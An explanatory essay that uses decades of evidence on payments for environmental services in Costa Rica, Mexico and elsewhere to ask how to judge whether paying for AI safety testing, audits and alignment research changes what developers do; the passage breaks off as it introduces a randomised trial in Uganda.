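# Does paying for AI safety work change what developers do? What payments for environmental services show

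## What additionality means and how it is calculated

Additionality is the part of a paid-for result that would not have happened without the payment. If a government pays a farmer to leave a wood standing, and the farmer never meant to cut it, the payment has added nothing. Economists have studied this problem closely in payments for environmental services (PES), voluntary contracts that pay land users on condition that they protect or restore nature that benefits others. Costa Rica began a country-wide programme in 1997, one of the first in a developing country, and Mexico, Ecuador and others have run their own. The same problem now arises when governments, charities and some AI companies pay, or propose to pay, for work meant to keep AI systems from doing harm, because some of that work would have happened anyway.

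### Why forests and AI safety both attract payment

Forests filter water for towns downstream, store carbon and shelter wildlife, but the people who benefit usually pay the forest's owner nothing. Economists call such effects on other people externalities. *Designing payments for environmental services in theory and practice* (Engel, Pagiola and Wunder, 2008) explains that owners often clear forest because pasture or crops earn them more, even where everyone else loses more than the owner gains. Some of the benefits, most clearly carbon storage, are also public goods, which means that nobody can be excluded from them and one person's use leaves no less for others. Each beneficiary can wait for the others to pay, so governments often act as the buyer.

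Payments for environmental services (PES) give landowners a financial reason to conserve. Suppose a hectare would earn its owner $60 a year more as pasture than as forest, and keeping the trees is worth $150 a year to people downstream. If the people downstream pay the owner between $60 and $150 a year to keep the trees, both sides are better off. Under a rule called conditionality, the payment shrinks or stops if the owner does not carry out the agreed action.

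A government could tax land clearing instead of paying landowners not to clear. Engel and colleagues rank subsidies such as payments for environmental services (PES) below taxes in theory, partly because a subsidy can go to people who would have behaved well anyway. Governments still choose payments where landowners are poor, or powerful enough to steer policy away from a tax. Poverty is not a reason to pay large AI developers. Engel and colleagues also limit PES to problems caused by externalities. Landowners who don't know that a practice would be profitable need information instead, and those who can't borrow to adopt it need credit.

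*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies the public-goods argument to AI. A developer that makes its systems safer bears the cost, while people everywhere share the benefit, including those who never buy its products. A rival can rely on others' caution and spend nothing. If enough companies and countries reason this way, they do less safety work than they would collectively want.

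*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one version of the shortfall mathematically. A provider sells access to a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. The provider's safety training helps every agency, but the provider recovers only part of that gain through the access fees it negotiates, so it may invest too little. Competition, by contrast, generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. Some safety work is therefore profitable, and companies would do some of it without being paid to. The paper covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, where much of the harm would fall on people outside the market and the commercial motive is presumably weaker.

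How public the benefit is also depends on whether the developer publishes its findings. Any company can use a safety technique once it is published, but a secret technique protects few people besides the developer's own users. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, urge companies and countries to share much of what they learn about managing AI's risks, arguing that sharing often does little harm to their competitive position. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026), in *Racing to Safety*, propose a financial incentive to address the shortfall in safety research, much as PES does for environmental services. Their tax credit would raise the return on safety research without penalising other AI research.

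### Whom a payment changes

Measuring additionality requires knowing the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people, land or firms without the payment. Robalino, Pfaff and colleagues (2021), in *Can we increase the impacts from payments for ecosystem services?*, use a simple land-use model to show why this matters. The model ranks all the forested land in a country by *R*, the profit an owner would gain by clearing it rather than keeping the trees. Every owner is then offered the same payment, *P*, for leaving the forest alone.

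- Where *R* is below zero, clearing loses money, as it may on steep land or far from a market. These owners keep the forest with or without the payment, and they gain by signing.
- Where *R* lies between zero and *P*, owners would clear if nobody paid them, but the payment is worth more than the profit from clearing. They sign, and the forest stands.
- Where *R* is above *P*, the payment is too small. These owners turn it down and clear.

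Only land with *R* between zero and *P* yields additional forest, so the programme's impact is the share of its enrolled land in that range. If none of the enrolled land is in that range, the programme has no effect on the forest, even if every owner keeps their contract.

An inspector can't tell which band a parcel belongs to, because enrolled forest looks the same in both. Researchers therefore estimate the counterfactual, called a baseline, and measure a programme's effect against it. Robalino and colleagues use matching, comparing paid land with unpaid land that has similar observed characteristics, such as slope and distance to roads, and measuring how much of the unpaid land lost its trees.

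The method works only if similar land exists outside the programme. Otherwise, in the model, the estimate can be completely wrong. Suppose a programme enrolled all the land that its payment could save and nothing else. The unpaid forest left for comparison would be land that nobody wants to clear, so the estimated effect would be zero even though the programme had saved every hectare it enrolled. If the programme instead enrolled all the land that was never in danger, and researchers compared it with unpaid forest that owners were about to clear, they would credit the programme with saving every hectare when it had saved none. The comparison is possible when some owners of similar land had not heard of the programme or were turned away for lack of funds.

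Past behaviour is an easier baseline to measure. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a 25 percent tax credit for AI companies' spending on safety and security research if that spending exceeds the previous year's. Tax inspectors could check this in the company's accounts, but last year's budget is a poor guide to what a fast-growing company would have spent this year. A developer that spent $100 million last year and had already planned to spend $130 million this year would appear to have added $30 million because of the credit. A baseline that moves every year also gives companies a reason to spend less in one year so that the next year's increase looks larger. Engel and colleagues recommend taking the baseline from a period before anyone designed the programme, which removes that incentive.

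In the land-use model, everyone who signs a contract keeps it, but in practice an owner can sign and still clear the land. To allow for this, we can sort landowners by whether they would comply without payment and whether they apply for it. Those who sign may keep or break the contract, which gives five groups.

| Would comply unpaid? | Applies? | After signing | What the payment achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
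| Yes | Yes | Complies | Nothing changes; the programme pays for what it would have had free |
| Yes | No | Never signs | Nothing changes; the owner provides the service at no cost to the programme |
| No | Yes | Complies | An additional result |
| No | Yes | Breaks the contract | Nothing changes; the money is lost unless the programme withholds it |
| No | No | Never signs | The harm goes ahead |

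An agency can identify owners who break their contracts through inspections, but it cannot learn from them which of the compliant owners would have complied without payment. It can therefore report perfect compliance for a programme that has no additionality.

### The arithmetic

Three formulas turn these ideas into numbers.

*effect = outcome with the payment − outcome without it*

*additional share = effect ÷ units paid for*

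*cost per additional unit = price per unit ÷ additional share*

Suppose a programme pays 100 owners $100 each to keep a wood for a year, and all 100 comply. Without the payment, 80 would have kept their woods and 20 would have cleared them. The effect of the programme is therefore 100 minus 80, or 20 woods, and the additional share is 20 divided by 100, or 20 percent. The programme spent $10,000 to keep 20 woods that would have been cleared, so each one cost $500, which is the $100 payment divided by the additional share of 0.2.

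Enforcement changes the cost of each wood saved. Suppose 10 of the 20 owners who would have cleared their woods sign up but clear them anyway. The programme then saves only 10 woods, and the cost of each rises to $1,000. If it catches those 10 owners and withholds their payments, it spends $9,000 on the other 90, and the cost falls to $900.

Small errors in the counterfactual matter most when the additional share is low. If each payment is $100, each change costs $200 when 50 percent of payments are additional and $2,000 when 5 percent are. If an evaluator can only narrow the share to between 5 and 15 percent, the cost per change could be anywhere from about $667 to $2,000. Real estimates can be at least that uncertain. *Payments for environmental services in Costa Rica* (Pagiola, 2008) collects estimates for the country's early contracts that range from almost no impact to about 38 percent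 of contracts being additional.

A larger payment raises the additional share but doesn't necessarily lower the cost per change. Suppose that raising the payment from $100 to $150 brings in 10 more owners, all of whom would otherwise have cleared their woods. The additional share rises from 20 to 27 percent, but the programme now pays the higher rate to all 110 owners, so the cost per change rises from $500 to $550. The extra spending comes to $650 for each of the 10 extra woods saved. Whether that is too much depends on what a saved wood is worth to everyone else. Robalino and colleagues acknowledge that a programme with a low additional share can still be worth its cost.

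### When paying for nothing does harm

Pagiola distinguishes three ways in which a PES programme can be inefficient. It can offer too little, so that landowners keep using land in ways that do society more harm than good. It can cause a change that costs more than the resulting services are worth. Or it can pay for practices that landowners would have adopted anyway, which is a lack of additionality.

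The hectare that earns $60 more as pasture, and whose trees are worth $150 to others, shows the difference. If the government offers $40, the owner refuses and clears the land, and society loses $90 that an offer above $60 would have saved. If the trees were worth only $30 to others, a payment of $70 would preserve them at a net loss to society of $30. But if the government pays $100 to an owner who would have kept the forest anyway, the programme wastes that part of its budget, while society as a whole loses nothing because the money only moves from taxpayers to the owner.

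Pagiola allows two exceptions, and both are common. Most programmes have limited funds, so a payment that changes nothing uses up money that could have saved a forest elsewhere. Writing contracts and checking compliance also costs money. In Costa Rica, fees to the foresters who draw up plans and check compliance took about 15 percent of the payment. At that rate, the 80 owners in the example who never meant to clear would spend $1,200 on plans and inspections. A low flat payment makes two of the three failures likely at once, because it attracts owners who give up nothing by signing and is too small to persuade many of those who would clear.

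### What would count as additional in AI safety

Paid safety work in AI comes in three kinds: testing by the developer, outside audits and alignment research. Each needs its own counterfactual.

Developers' tests include model evaluations, which measure how a model performs on particular tasks, and red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack a model to find its weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both as established practice at many AI companies. A payment for testing is therefore additional only to the extent that it leads a company to run tests it would have skipped, or to test earlier or more thoroughly than it had planned. Even a new test may not change the model. If the aim is a safer model, the effects to measure are fixes to faults the developer would otherwise have missed and releases it delayed because of the test results.

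An outside audit is an examination of a developer's models or safety practices by a body the developer does not control. Audits vary greatly in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. A payment is therefore additional if the developer would otherwise have had no audit or a shallower one. Paying for the level of audit that a developer had already commissioned adds nothing, even if the audit is excellent.

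Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems act as their designers intend. The counterfactual for a grant in this field includes what other funders and researchers would have done, as well as what the recipient would have done, because someone else might have paid for the project or reached the same result soon afterwards. One example is the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund has £27 million to give, about £5.6 million of it from OpenAI, and made its first grants to 60 projects. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company's contribution as raising the number of already vetted projects that the fund can support in the current round. This is in effect a claim of additionality. It is more precise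 than most donors' claims because the counterfactual is specific: good proposals that had passed review would have gone without money. The claim is true for any project that no other funder would have supported.

More research also doesn't make AI safer by itself, because developers have to use the results. Bengio and colleagues note that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents if developers had used them. A grant can fund a wholly additional discovery, one that nobody would have made without the money, and still not change any product.

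The formulas apply to all three kinds of work, but the comparison they depend on is much harder to make for AI developers than for forests. Robalino and colleagues sampled 50,000 random points across Costa Rica and kept the 9,933 that were forested, of which 9,171 lay outside the payment programme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists safety frameworks from 12 AI developers. If a government paid all 12 for the same tests, there might be no similar unpaid company left for estimating what they would have done without the money.

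## Costa Rica's forest payments and the dispute over their effect

Costa Rica's payment programme left out about nine-tenths of the country's forest, so economists had plenty of unpaid land to compare with the paid land. After two decades of comparisons, they still disagree, with estimates of the share of forest attributable to the payments ranging from zero to 38 percent. The studies cover different places and years and use different denominators, which explains much of the spread, though probably not all of it.

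### An old subsidy with a new justification

The programme grew out of support for the timber industry. In the 1970s Costa Rica, worried about running short of wood, began giving tax rebates to companies that planted trees. In 1986 it extended the support to landowners who paid too little tax to benefit from a rebate, and in 1995 it began paying owners who kept natural forest standing. Pagiola reports that these schemes financed more than 150,000 hectares. Under the Forest Law of 1996, the government kept the schemes' institutions and payment rates but justified the payments by the services forests provide (the law lists carbon storage, water, biodiversity and scenery). Most of the money now came from a tax on fossil fuels, which supplied about $10 million a year by the mid-2000s.

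Forest conservation contracts lasted five years and were renewable. They paid the same rate almost everywhere, $40 per hectare a year in 1997 and $43 by 2005. The owner promised to keep out loggers, hunters, livestock and fire, and a licensed forester checked the land before every payment except the first. By the end of 2005 the programme covered 270,000 hectares, nearly all of it under conservation contracts. FONAFIFO, the public fund that runs the programme, could typically afford to enrol about a third of the land that owners offered.

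Pagiola takes the long queue as a sign that clearing forest was not very profitable in many areas. Robalino and Pfaff (2013), in *Ecopayments and Deforestation in Costa Rica*, cite returns from cattle ranching of $8 to $125 per hectare a year, depending on the land. In some watersheds where power companies and other water users paid for conservation, FONAFIFO could not find enough applicants at the standard payment. In one, it raised the offer to $67 to compete with other land uses.

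The 1996 law also banned clearing forest. Owners outside the programme could still cut up to 40 percent of their larger trees, a right that participants gave up, but conservation contracts mostly paid people to obey the law. Evaluations therefore mainly measure how much illegal clearing the programme prevented.

FONAFIFO never made additionality an objective. Its approach, Pagiola writes, was to "recognize" the services of whoever provides them, and with enough money it would have paid every forest owner. Mongabay's *Do Costa Rica's payments for environmental services work* (2007), a news report on one of the early evaluations, also describes the programme as not explicitly intended to reduce deforestation. Sills, Arriagada and colleagues (2008), in *Impact of Costa Rica's Program of Payments for Environmental Services*, disagree and say its obvious goal is less deforestation and more forest.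 Lawmakers also wanted to raise rural incomes, but Arriagada, Sills and colleagues (2015), in *Do Payments Pay Off*, found no detectable gain in wealth or self-reported well-being among 50 participating households, which received more than $3,000 a year on average. If the agency's aim was to reward forest owners, paying for forest that was never in danger was not a mistake, but many of the programme's admirers have credited it with reducing deforestation.

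### Estimates from the first decade

Admirers of the payments argue from timing. According to Robalino and Pfaff, Costa Rica lost about 1 percent of its forest a year between 1986 and 1997, and about 0.2 percent a year between 1997, when payments began, and 2000. But 0.2 percent was also the rate on forest without a contract, so clearing had slowed on land that received no money. At the time, the ban was new, ecotourism was growing, and ranching had become less attractive in places. Some sources still argue from timing. *Payments to Landowners for Forest Conservation* (Stamm 2025) describes the law and its payments, then notes that the country has since reversed its deforestation. Environment for Development, a research network, lists the payments among the measures that helped raise forest cover to about 54 percent of the country.

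The highest estimate comes from a 2006 study by Tattenbach and colleagues, which FONAFIFO published. They modelled clearing between 1996 and 2000 in the districts of one region, the central volcanic range, and used the model to estimate how much forest the whole country would have had in 2005 without the programme. According to Pagiola, they concluded that the payments had saved 108,000 hectares of forest. With 270,000 hectares under contract, this means that about 38 percent of conservation contracts were additional (the rounded figures give 40). The share was 13 percent where the risk of deforestation was low and 47 percent where it was high.

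That estimate is hard to reconcile with how little forest the country was losing. Unpaid forest shrank by about 0.6 percent between 1997 and 2000 and by about 2.5 percent between 2000 and 2005, or roughly 3 percent in all. For 38 percent of the contracts to be additional, owners of enrolled land would have had to clear it about twelve times as fast as owners of unpaid land did. Landowners with the most to gain from clearing were the least likely to sign, so enrolled land would probably have been cleared more slowly than unpaid land. The gap might be smaller if the payments also discouraged clearing on unpaid land, or if the satellite maps missed some of the losses. Extending a model of one region to the whole country may account for more of it.

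*Costa Rica's Payment for Environmental Services Program* (Sánchez-Azofeifa, Pfaff and colleagues, 2007) used satellite maps of the whole country and found that deforestation between 1997 and 2000 was not significantly lower in areas that received payments. The paper suggested that other conservation policies, including some older than the programme, might explain the national decline. It measured deforestation in squares several kilometres across, most of which would have contained both forest that received payments and forest that did not, so a small effect of the payments would be easy to miss.

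Robalino and Pfaff avoided this problem by drawing 50,000 random points across the country and keeping the 10,108 that lay in private forest in 1997. Depending on how they matched paid points with unpaid ones, they estimated that the payments prevented the loss of between zero and 0.2 percent of the enrolled land each year, or at most about half a percent over three years. The effect was small mainly because owners were clearing so little forest anywhere. But the enrolled land was also at lower risk. Robalino and Pfaff used the pattern of clearing in the previous decade to predict losses after 1997, and the predicted losses were lower for land under contract than for the rest. In those years FONAFIFO accepted applications in the order they arrived and did not try to select threatened forest.

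From 2000 the government chose applicants by environmental criteria, and the effect grew. Robalino and colleagues estimate that the contracts of 2000–2005 prevented clearing on 2 to 3 percent of the enrolled land over five years. Clearing had increased across the country, and the new contracts were also in somewhat better places. Using several methods, the researchers estimate that contracts at the 1997–1999 sites would have saved about one percentage point less than those at the new sites under the heavier pressure of 2000–2005. The estimates are higher on flatter land, at about 3.4 to 4.3 percent, than on steeper land, at 0.5 to 1.3 percent. The researchers found little or no effect by any method in forest far from the capital, San José.

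Unpaid forest lost 2.47 percent of its area in those five years, so an effect of about 2.5 percent means that the contracts stopped nearly all the clearing expected on enrolled land. However, the estimate depends on very few cases, because so little clearing was expected even without payment. At the unpaid rate, about 14 of the 556 paid points would have lost their trees. None did, but Robalino and colleagues had first dropped 10 other points inside the contract boundaries that had been cleared. They suspected that the boundaries had taken in unpaid land belonging to the same farmers, and they preferred to err towards a larger effect. If those 10 were really contract violations, the programme saved only about 4 points out of 566, or 0.7 percent.

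Landowners' own answers suggest a larger effect. In a 2002 telephone survey that Sills and colleagues cite, 45 percent of 100 participants said they would have conserved their forest without the programme, and 22 percent said they would have turned it over to crops or cattle. That 22 percent is about nine times the share of land that Robalino and colleagues found the contracts to have saved. Some owners may have been thinking well beyond the five years of a contract, and those who hope to renew have a reason to exaggerate the threat. The wording of the question also matters. When Sills and colleagues put a similar question to 50 participants in Sarapiquí, in the north-east, they asked them to imagine that no law restricted the use of their forest. About a third said they would raise cattle and about a third said they would produce timber, but they were answering as if the ban did not exist.

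Sarapiquí has also produced the largest effect measured against a comparison group. A local foundation, FUNDECOR, had promoted the programme in the parts of the region where it thought forest was most at risk, and Sills and colleagues chose the site partly because this improved their chances of finding an effect. They interviewed 50 owners who had signed early contracts and kept renewing them, and 150 who had never had one. By the owners' account, the paid farms ended up with 3 to 10 hectares more mature forest than similar unpaid farms. In the full analysis, published in 2012, Arriagada and colleagues compared the 50 farms with 152 unpaid ones and estimated the gain at 11 to 17 percent of the contracted area over eight years, or about 10 hectares on the average farm, which had 76 hectares under contract.

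### One effect, several percentages

Suppose a programme enrols 1,000 hectares, of which the owners would otherwise have cleared 25. If every owner keeps the contract, the programme prevents 100 percent of the expected clearing, but it spends 97.5 percent of its money on forest that the owners would not have cleared anyway. A supporter can accurately quote the first figure and a critic the second, because the first is a share of the threatened land and the second is a share of the enrolled land.

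The newest evaluation, *Payment for Ecosystem Services in Costa Rica* (Ordóñez, Murguia and colleagues, 2023), studied landowners who applied from 2016 onwards. It found that joining the programme cut the rate of deforestation by between 81 and 87 percent. But the average property would have lost only about a tenth of a hectare without the programme, so the saving came to 0.09 hectares per property. That is the area of a single pixel, the smallest patch that the satellite data can register. The total area of forest on the properties did not measurably change.

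Ordóñez and colleagues have a better comparison group than most studies. All 2,619 landowners in their data had applied and scored high enough to be accepted, but only 774 enrolled. The researchers compared how clearing changed on the two sets of properties before and after enrolment, which removes any fixed difference between them. An earlier version, *Payment for Ecosystem Services in Costa Rica* (2022), also found a significant effect in the first year, using a pool of 3,495 first-time applicants. It remains unclear why the other eligible owners didn't enrol. If some had found a more profitable use for the land, they would have cleared more than the participants anyway, and the comparison would exaggerate the payments' effect. One of the co-authors also directs the programme at FONAFIFO, though a result of 0.09 hectares is not very favourable to it.

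| Evaluation | Land and period | Compared with | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tattenbach and colleagues | Districts in one region, 1996–2000, extended to the whole country in 2005 | A model's prediction without payments | About 38% of contracted area |
| Sánchez-Azofeifa and colleagues | Squares of land nationwide, 1997–2000 | Areas without payments | Not significant |
| Robalino and Pfaff | Points in private forest, 1997–2000 | Similar unpaid points | 0 to 0.2% of enrolled land a year |
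| Robalino and colleagues | Points in private forest, 2000–2005 | Similar unpaid points | 2 to 3% of enrolled land over five years |
| Arriagada and colleagues (2012) | 50 farms in Sarapiquí, eight years | 152 unpaid farms nearby | 11 to 17% of contracted area |
| Ordóñez and colleagues | Properties of recent applicants, 2010–2019 | Eligible applicants who did not enrol | 81 to 87% less clearing, or 0.09 hectares per property |

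The estimates also cover periods of different lengths, so they are easier to compare as annual rates. The estimates from matched points are between zero and 0.2 percent a year for the first contracts and between 0.4 and 0.6 percent for the next ones. The Sarapiquí result is between 1.4 and 2.1 percent a year. That is still several times larger, but the gap is narrower than a comparison of 17 percent with half a percent would suggest.

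Some of the remaining gap comes from what the researchers counted. A random point inside a contract can only show whether forest present at the start remains. In Sarapiquí the researchers measured forest on the whole farm, including young forest growing back outside the contracted land, but divided the gain by the contracted area alone. The same 10-hectare gain would be 6 percent of the average farm's full 165 hectares. The 50 farms were also a favourable sample, since their owners had stayed in the programme from the start and FUNDECOR had looked for land at risk.

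The estimated effect can depend on the size of the land units compared, even for the same programme and period. In *Deforestation Impacts of Environmental Services Payments* (2008), a working paper on the 2000–2005 contracts, Robalino, Pfaff and colleagues compared individual points and estimated that the payments prevented deforestation on about 0.4 percent of enrolled land a year. When they compared squares five kilometres across, the estimate nearly doubled, to 0.78 percent. Larger units can capture effects on neighbouring land, good or bad, but they make it harder to distinguish landowners who were paid from those who weren't.

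Neighbours are a problematic comparison group because they resemble participants most closely but are also the most exposed to the programme. Participants whom Sills and colleagues interviewed in Sarapiquí reported an average of 14 visits from an environmental agency over ten years. Their immediate neighbours reported about two, and owners elsewhere in the district fewer than one. If the inspectors' presence deters neighbours from clearing, they will keep more forest than they would have without the programme, and comparing participants with them will understate its effect.

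### What a saved hectare cost

A five-year conservation contract paid about $210 per hectare. If 2.5 percent of enrolled land would have been cleared without a contract, each hectare saved cost $210 divided by 0.025, or $8,400. At Tattenbach's estimate of 38 percent, the cost is about $550. In the first three years, the effect was at most 0.2 percent a year for an annual payment of $42, so each hectare saved cost at least $21,000. The estimated cost also varied with slope. By one of Robalino and colleagues' methods, the contracts of 2000–2005 saved 3.6 percent of flatter land and 0.8 percent of steeper land, at a cost of about $5,800 and $26,000 per hectare saved. These figures exclude the cost of running the programme.

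Even $8,400 may be a fair price for a hectare of tropical forest. Tattenbach and colleagues assumed that a hectare holds about 100 tonnes of carbon, which would become roughly 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide if all of it reached the air. At $8,400 a hectare, avoiding those emissions costs about $23 a tonne, provided that the owner doesn't clear the land once the contract ends. Ordóñez and colleagues estimate $71 a tonne for the recent contracts. They also trained a computer model to predict which properties were likely to lose the most forest, and found that the programme was enrolling hardly more of them than random selection would. They estimate that paying only the owners of those properties would lower the cost to $41 a tonne, though the larger effect on high-risk properties was not statistically significant.

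Forest area is also only a measurable proxy for the services the law was meant to secure, so saving a hectare does not guarantee them. Tattenbach and colleagues found that only 35 percent of the land under conservation contracts lay upstream of anyone who used surface water. A decade into the programme, Pagiola noted that it closely monitored whether owners honoured their contracts but had little information on whether the forests provided the intended services. Measuring this is difficult, and Bárbara Viguera of Environment for Development has been studying the payments' effects on water since 2022.

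The programme also paid people to plant trees for timber, and Pagiola judged these contracts much more likely to be fully additional. Few landowners planted even when offered about $550 per hectare over five years, so few would probably have planted without payment. FONAFIFO could never spend its whole plantation budget and moved most of it to conservation each year. When it offered a smaller payment to owners who had already established a plantation with their own money, it signed only 36 contracts. If every plantation contract was additional, a planted hectare cost $550, a fraction of the likely price of a protected one. This is an inference from weak demand, since nobody compared paid with unpaid planters, and a timber plantation is a poor substitute for old forest. Still, weak demand for planting contracts was a better sign of additionality than the queue for conservation contracts, which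 was a warning even though it is often taken as proof of the programme's success. Payments for planting stopped after five years, however, and many owners struggled to maintain their trees until the harvest at about twenty years.

### Payments as the political price of a ban

All these comparisons set paid land against unpaid land in the same country, and the ban on clearing covered both. If landowners put up with the ban because payments came with it, then the payments helped save some of the forest that the ban protected. Comparing parcels cannot reveal this effect, because it would be present on paid and unpaid land alike. Pagiola calls the payments "in a sense" a quid pro quo for the restrictions and thinks that opposition might have been much stronger without the payments. Robalino and colleagues also suggest that the payments may work mostly as compensation to farmers for limits on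 the use of their land.

If Costa Rica had about 2.7 million hectares of forest, the fall in clearing from 1 percent to 0.2 percent a year kept about 21,600 hectares a year standing. The contracts directly saved about 1,350 hectares a year (2.5 percent of 270,000 hectares over five years). By this rough calculation, the payments' political effect would equal their direct effect if, by making the ban possible, they caused only about 6 percent of the national decline in clearing.

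To establish that the payments slowed clearing by making the ban possible, someone would have to show that the legislature would have rejected or weakened the ban without them, and that the ban, rather than cattle prices or tourism, slowed the clearing. None of the evaluations tests either point. Costa Rica was already subsidising forest owners before the ban, so the new payments may have mattered less to its passage than it seems. Also, only about a tenth of the forest was under contract in 2005, so most of the owners whose land the ban restricted were getting nothing for it then. They may have accepted the ban in the hope of a contract later, or because they had no use for the land.

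If the bargain did work, it would also have pushed the estimated effect per parcel towards zero in every evaluation, because an effective ban leaves little illegal clearing for a contract to prevent. The low estimates are therefore what one would expect whether the payments secured a strong law or achieved nothing.

The same difficulty would arise if a government paid AI developers for outside audits to win their support for a law requiring them. Comparing paid with unpaid developers would miss the law's effect, so the evidence would have to come from the negotiations, for example, from which companies had opposed the law and what changed their minds.

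Other effects beyond the contracts can be detected. Sills and colleagues compared census tracts across the country and found that forest loss was no lower in tracts with contracts than in similar tracts without them. But forest grew back faster in the tracts with contracts, and the net gain was 7 to 11 percent of the area under contract. Conservation contracts covered only land that already had trees, and according to FONAFIFO, young forest had to be about five years old to qualify. Owners may have let pasture grow over in the hope of being paid for it later, in which case some of the programme's additional forest was on land it had not yet paid for.

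## What reviews and trials in other countries found

Costa Rica may be a poor guide to payments in general, because a ban on clearing had left its programme with little deforestation to prevent. By 2010 other countries also had schemes, and Pattanayak, Wunder and Ferraro reviewed the evidence from developing countries in *Show Me the Money* (2010). They asked whether, all else equal, payments deliver environmental services, or at least change land use in ways expected to produce those services.

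They concluded that programmes coordinated by governments had caused "modest or no reversal of deforestation". Case studies of smaller schemes, in which users of a service pay for it themselves, claimed larger effects. *Taking Stock* (Wunder, Engel and Pagiola, 2008) compares schemes including one in Pimampiro, Ecuador, where water users pay farmers upstream to protect the forest. There is good reason to expect more from such a scheme, because people who spend their own money on clean water want to know whether they are getting it and can stop paying if they aren't. A national agency may also be trying to relieve poverty or please landowners.

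Pattanayak and colleagues doubted the larger effects because few of the case studies had ruled out other explanations. Farmers might have kept their forest anyway, for instance because a conservation group was working in the same valley. A town organised enough to set up a payment scheme may already have been protecting its water supply. Researchers are also more likely to write about a small scheme that seems to be succeeding than about one that collapsed. User-financed schemes may well have been better than government ones, but nobody could tell without comparing them with similar places that had no scheme.

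### Mexico's national programme

Much of the early statistical evidence from outside Costa Rica came from Mexico. Since 2003 its forestry commission, CONAFOR, has paid landowners under five-year contracts to keep forest standing, mainly to protect water supplies. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *From Local Lessons to Global Scale* (2025), the government based the payment on what farmers would earn from growing maize. CONAFOR allocated about $450 million between 2003 and 2011 to enrol more than 2.6 million hectares, almost ten times the area that Costa Rica had under contract in 2005. As in Costa Rica, many of the payments at first went to forest at low risk of being cleared, according to *Paying for the hydrological services of Mexico's forests*, an early account of the programme.

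*Forest Conservation and Slippage* (Alix-Garcia, Shapiro and Sims, 2012) compared enrolled land with similar land whose owners had also applied to the programme. Owners in both groups had wanted a contract, so the groups did not differ in that respect. The payments halved deforestation on the enrolled land. But without them the owners would have cleared only about 0.8 percent of the land a year, so the programme saved about 0.4 percent a year, or 2 percent over a five-year contract. That is close to the 2 to 3 percent that Robalino and colleagues estimated for Costa Rica's contracts of 2000–2005.

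The cost per saved hectare was also similar. CONAFOR's $450 million comes to about $173 per enrolled hectare. If 2 percent of the enrolled land was saved, each saved hectare cost about $8,700, compared with $8,400 in Costa Rica. The $8,700 figure is rough because it applies a single estimate to nine years of contracts.

Later studies followed the land of participants and rejected applicants over several years. *Impacts of Mexico's payments for ecosystem services programme* (Alix-Garcia, Aronson and colleagues, 2015) used a satellite index of how green the land is, which falls when owners thin a forest as well as when they clear it. The index fell on both groups' land, but the programme reduced the decline by about 62 percent. *Only One Tree from Each Seed?* (Alix-Garcia, Sims and Yañez-Pagans, 2015), by three of the same researchers, puts the reduction in expected loss at 40 to 51 percent.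 In both studies, the two groups' land might have changed differently even without the payments, because CONAFOR chose whom to accept and increasingly favoured land at high risk.

The effect also varied within Mexico, and was larger on gentle slopes, near cities, on communally owned land and in less poor municipalities. Farming is more profitable on gentle slopes and near cities, so owners there have more reason to clear forest. CONAFOR became considerably better at selecting threatened forest between 2004 and 2010, although the average risk of clearing on enrolled land remained somewhat below the national average for forests. Innovations for Poverty Action, which tests anti-poverty programmes, credits the shift towards threatened forest with raising the programme's additionality.

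### Averages across programmes

*Effects of Payment for Environmental Services (PES) on Deforestation and Poverty* (Samii, Lisiecki and colleagues, 2014) is a systematic review, meaning that the researchers published their rules for finding and selecting studies before they began. Of the 1,382 articles their search returned, only 11 were quantitative evaluations that met their standards. Nine of those measured effects on forest, all in Costa Rica or Mexico.

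Payments lowered the annual rate of deforestation by an estimated 0.21 percentage points in the pooled studies that looked only at forest loss. At that rate, a programme with 1,000 hectares under contract would save about two hectares a year. The 95 percent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in the data, runs from 0.03 to 0.39 points, or from about a third of a hectare to four hectares. At Costa Rica's payment of about $42 per hectare a year, each hectare saved would cost about $20,000, with a range of about $11,000 to $140,000 across the interval.

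Studies that also counted regrowth gave larger estimates, including 0.5 points a year in Costa Rica and 1.6 in Mexico, though the lower end of the Mexican interval is close to zero. Samii and colleagues called the effect modest and the inefficiency high. They also warned that none of the studies was a randomised experiment, so hidden differences between participants and others could have distorted all their results.

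Five years later the evidence had grown without becoming much more reliable. Snilsveit, Stevenson and colleagues (2019), in *Incentives for climate mitigation in the land use sector*, found 44 impact evaluations of 18 programmes in 12 countries, but just over half of the evidence came from three long-running programmes in Mexico, Costa Rica and China. They gave just over half of the evaluations their worst rating, critical risk of bias. They found no measurement of environmental results for seven of the 18 programmes, although conservation or climate was a primary aim. If agencies and researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results, the average reported effect will be too high.

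Snilstveit and colleagues converted each result into a standardised mean difference because the evaluations measured forest in different ways. This is the average difference between land with payments and land without, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual pieces of land vary. They estimated that payments increased forest cover by 0.32 standard deviations and reduced deforestation by 0.12. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

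Converting results in this way can change how they look. Snilsveit and colleagues describe the article that found a 40 to 51 percent reduction in Mexico's expected losses as finding no substantive effect on forest cover. Both descriptions can be accurate, because halving a small loss barely changes the total area of forest, and the change looks even smaller beside the large differences between properties. When they removed this study, their estimate for forest cover rose from 0.32 to 0.43, so the average depends heavily on which programmes researchers have evaluated.

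### A lottery among Ugandan villages

In *Cash for carbon* (2017), Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues avoided the problem of hidden differences by choosing at random who would be offered payment. They worked in western Uganda, where forest owners were clearing land for subsistence farming and selling trees for timber and charcoal. About 85 percent of the owners they surveyed had cut trees in the previous three years.

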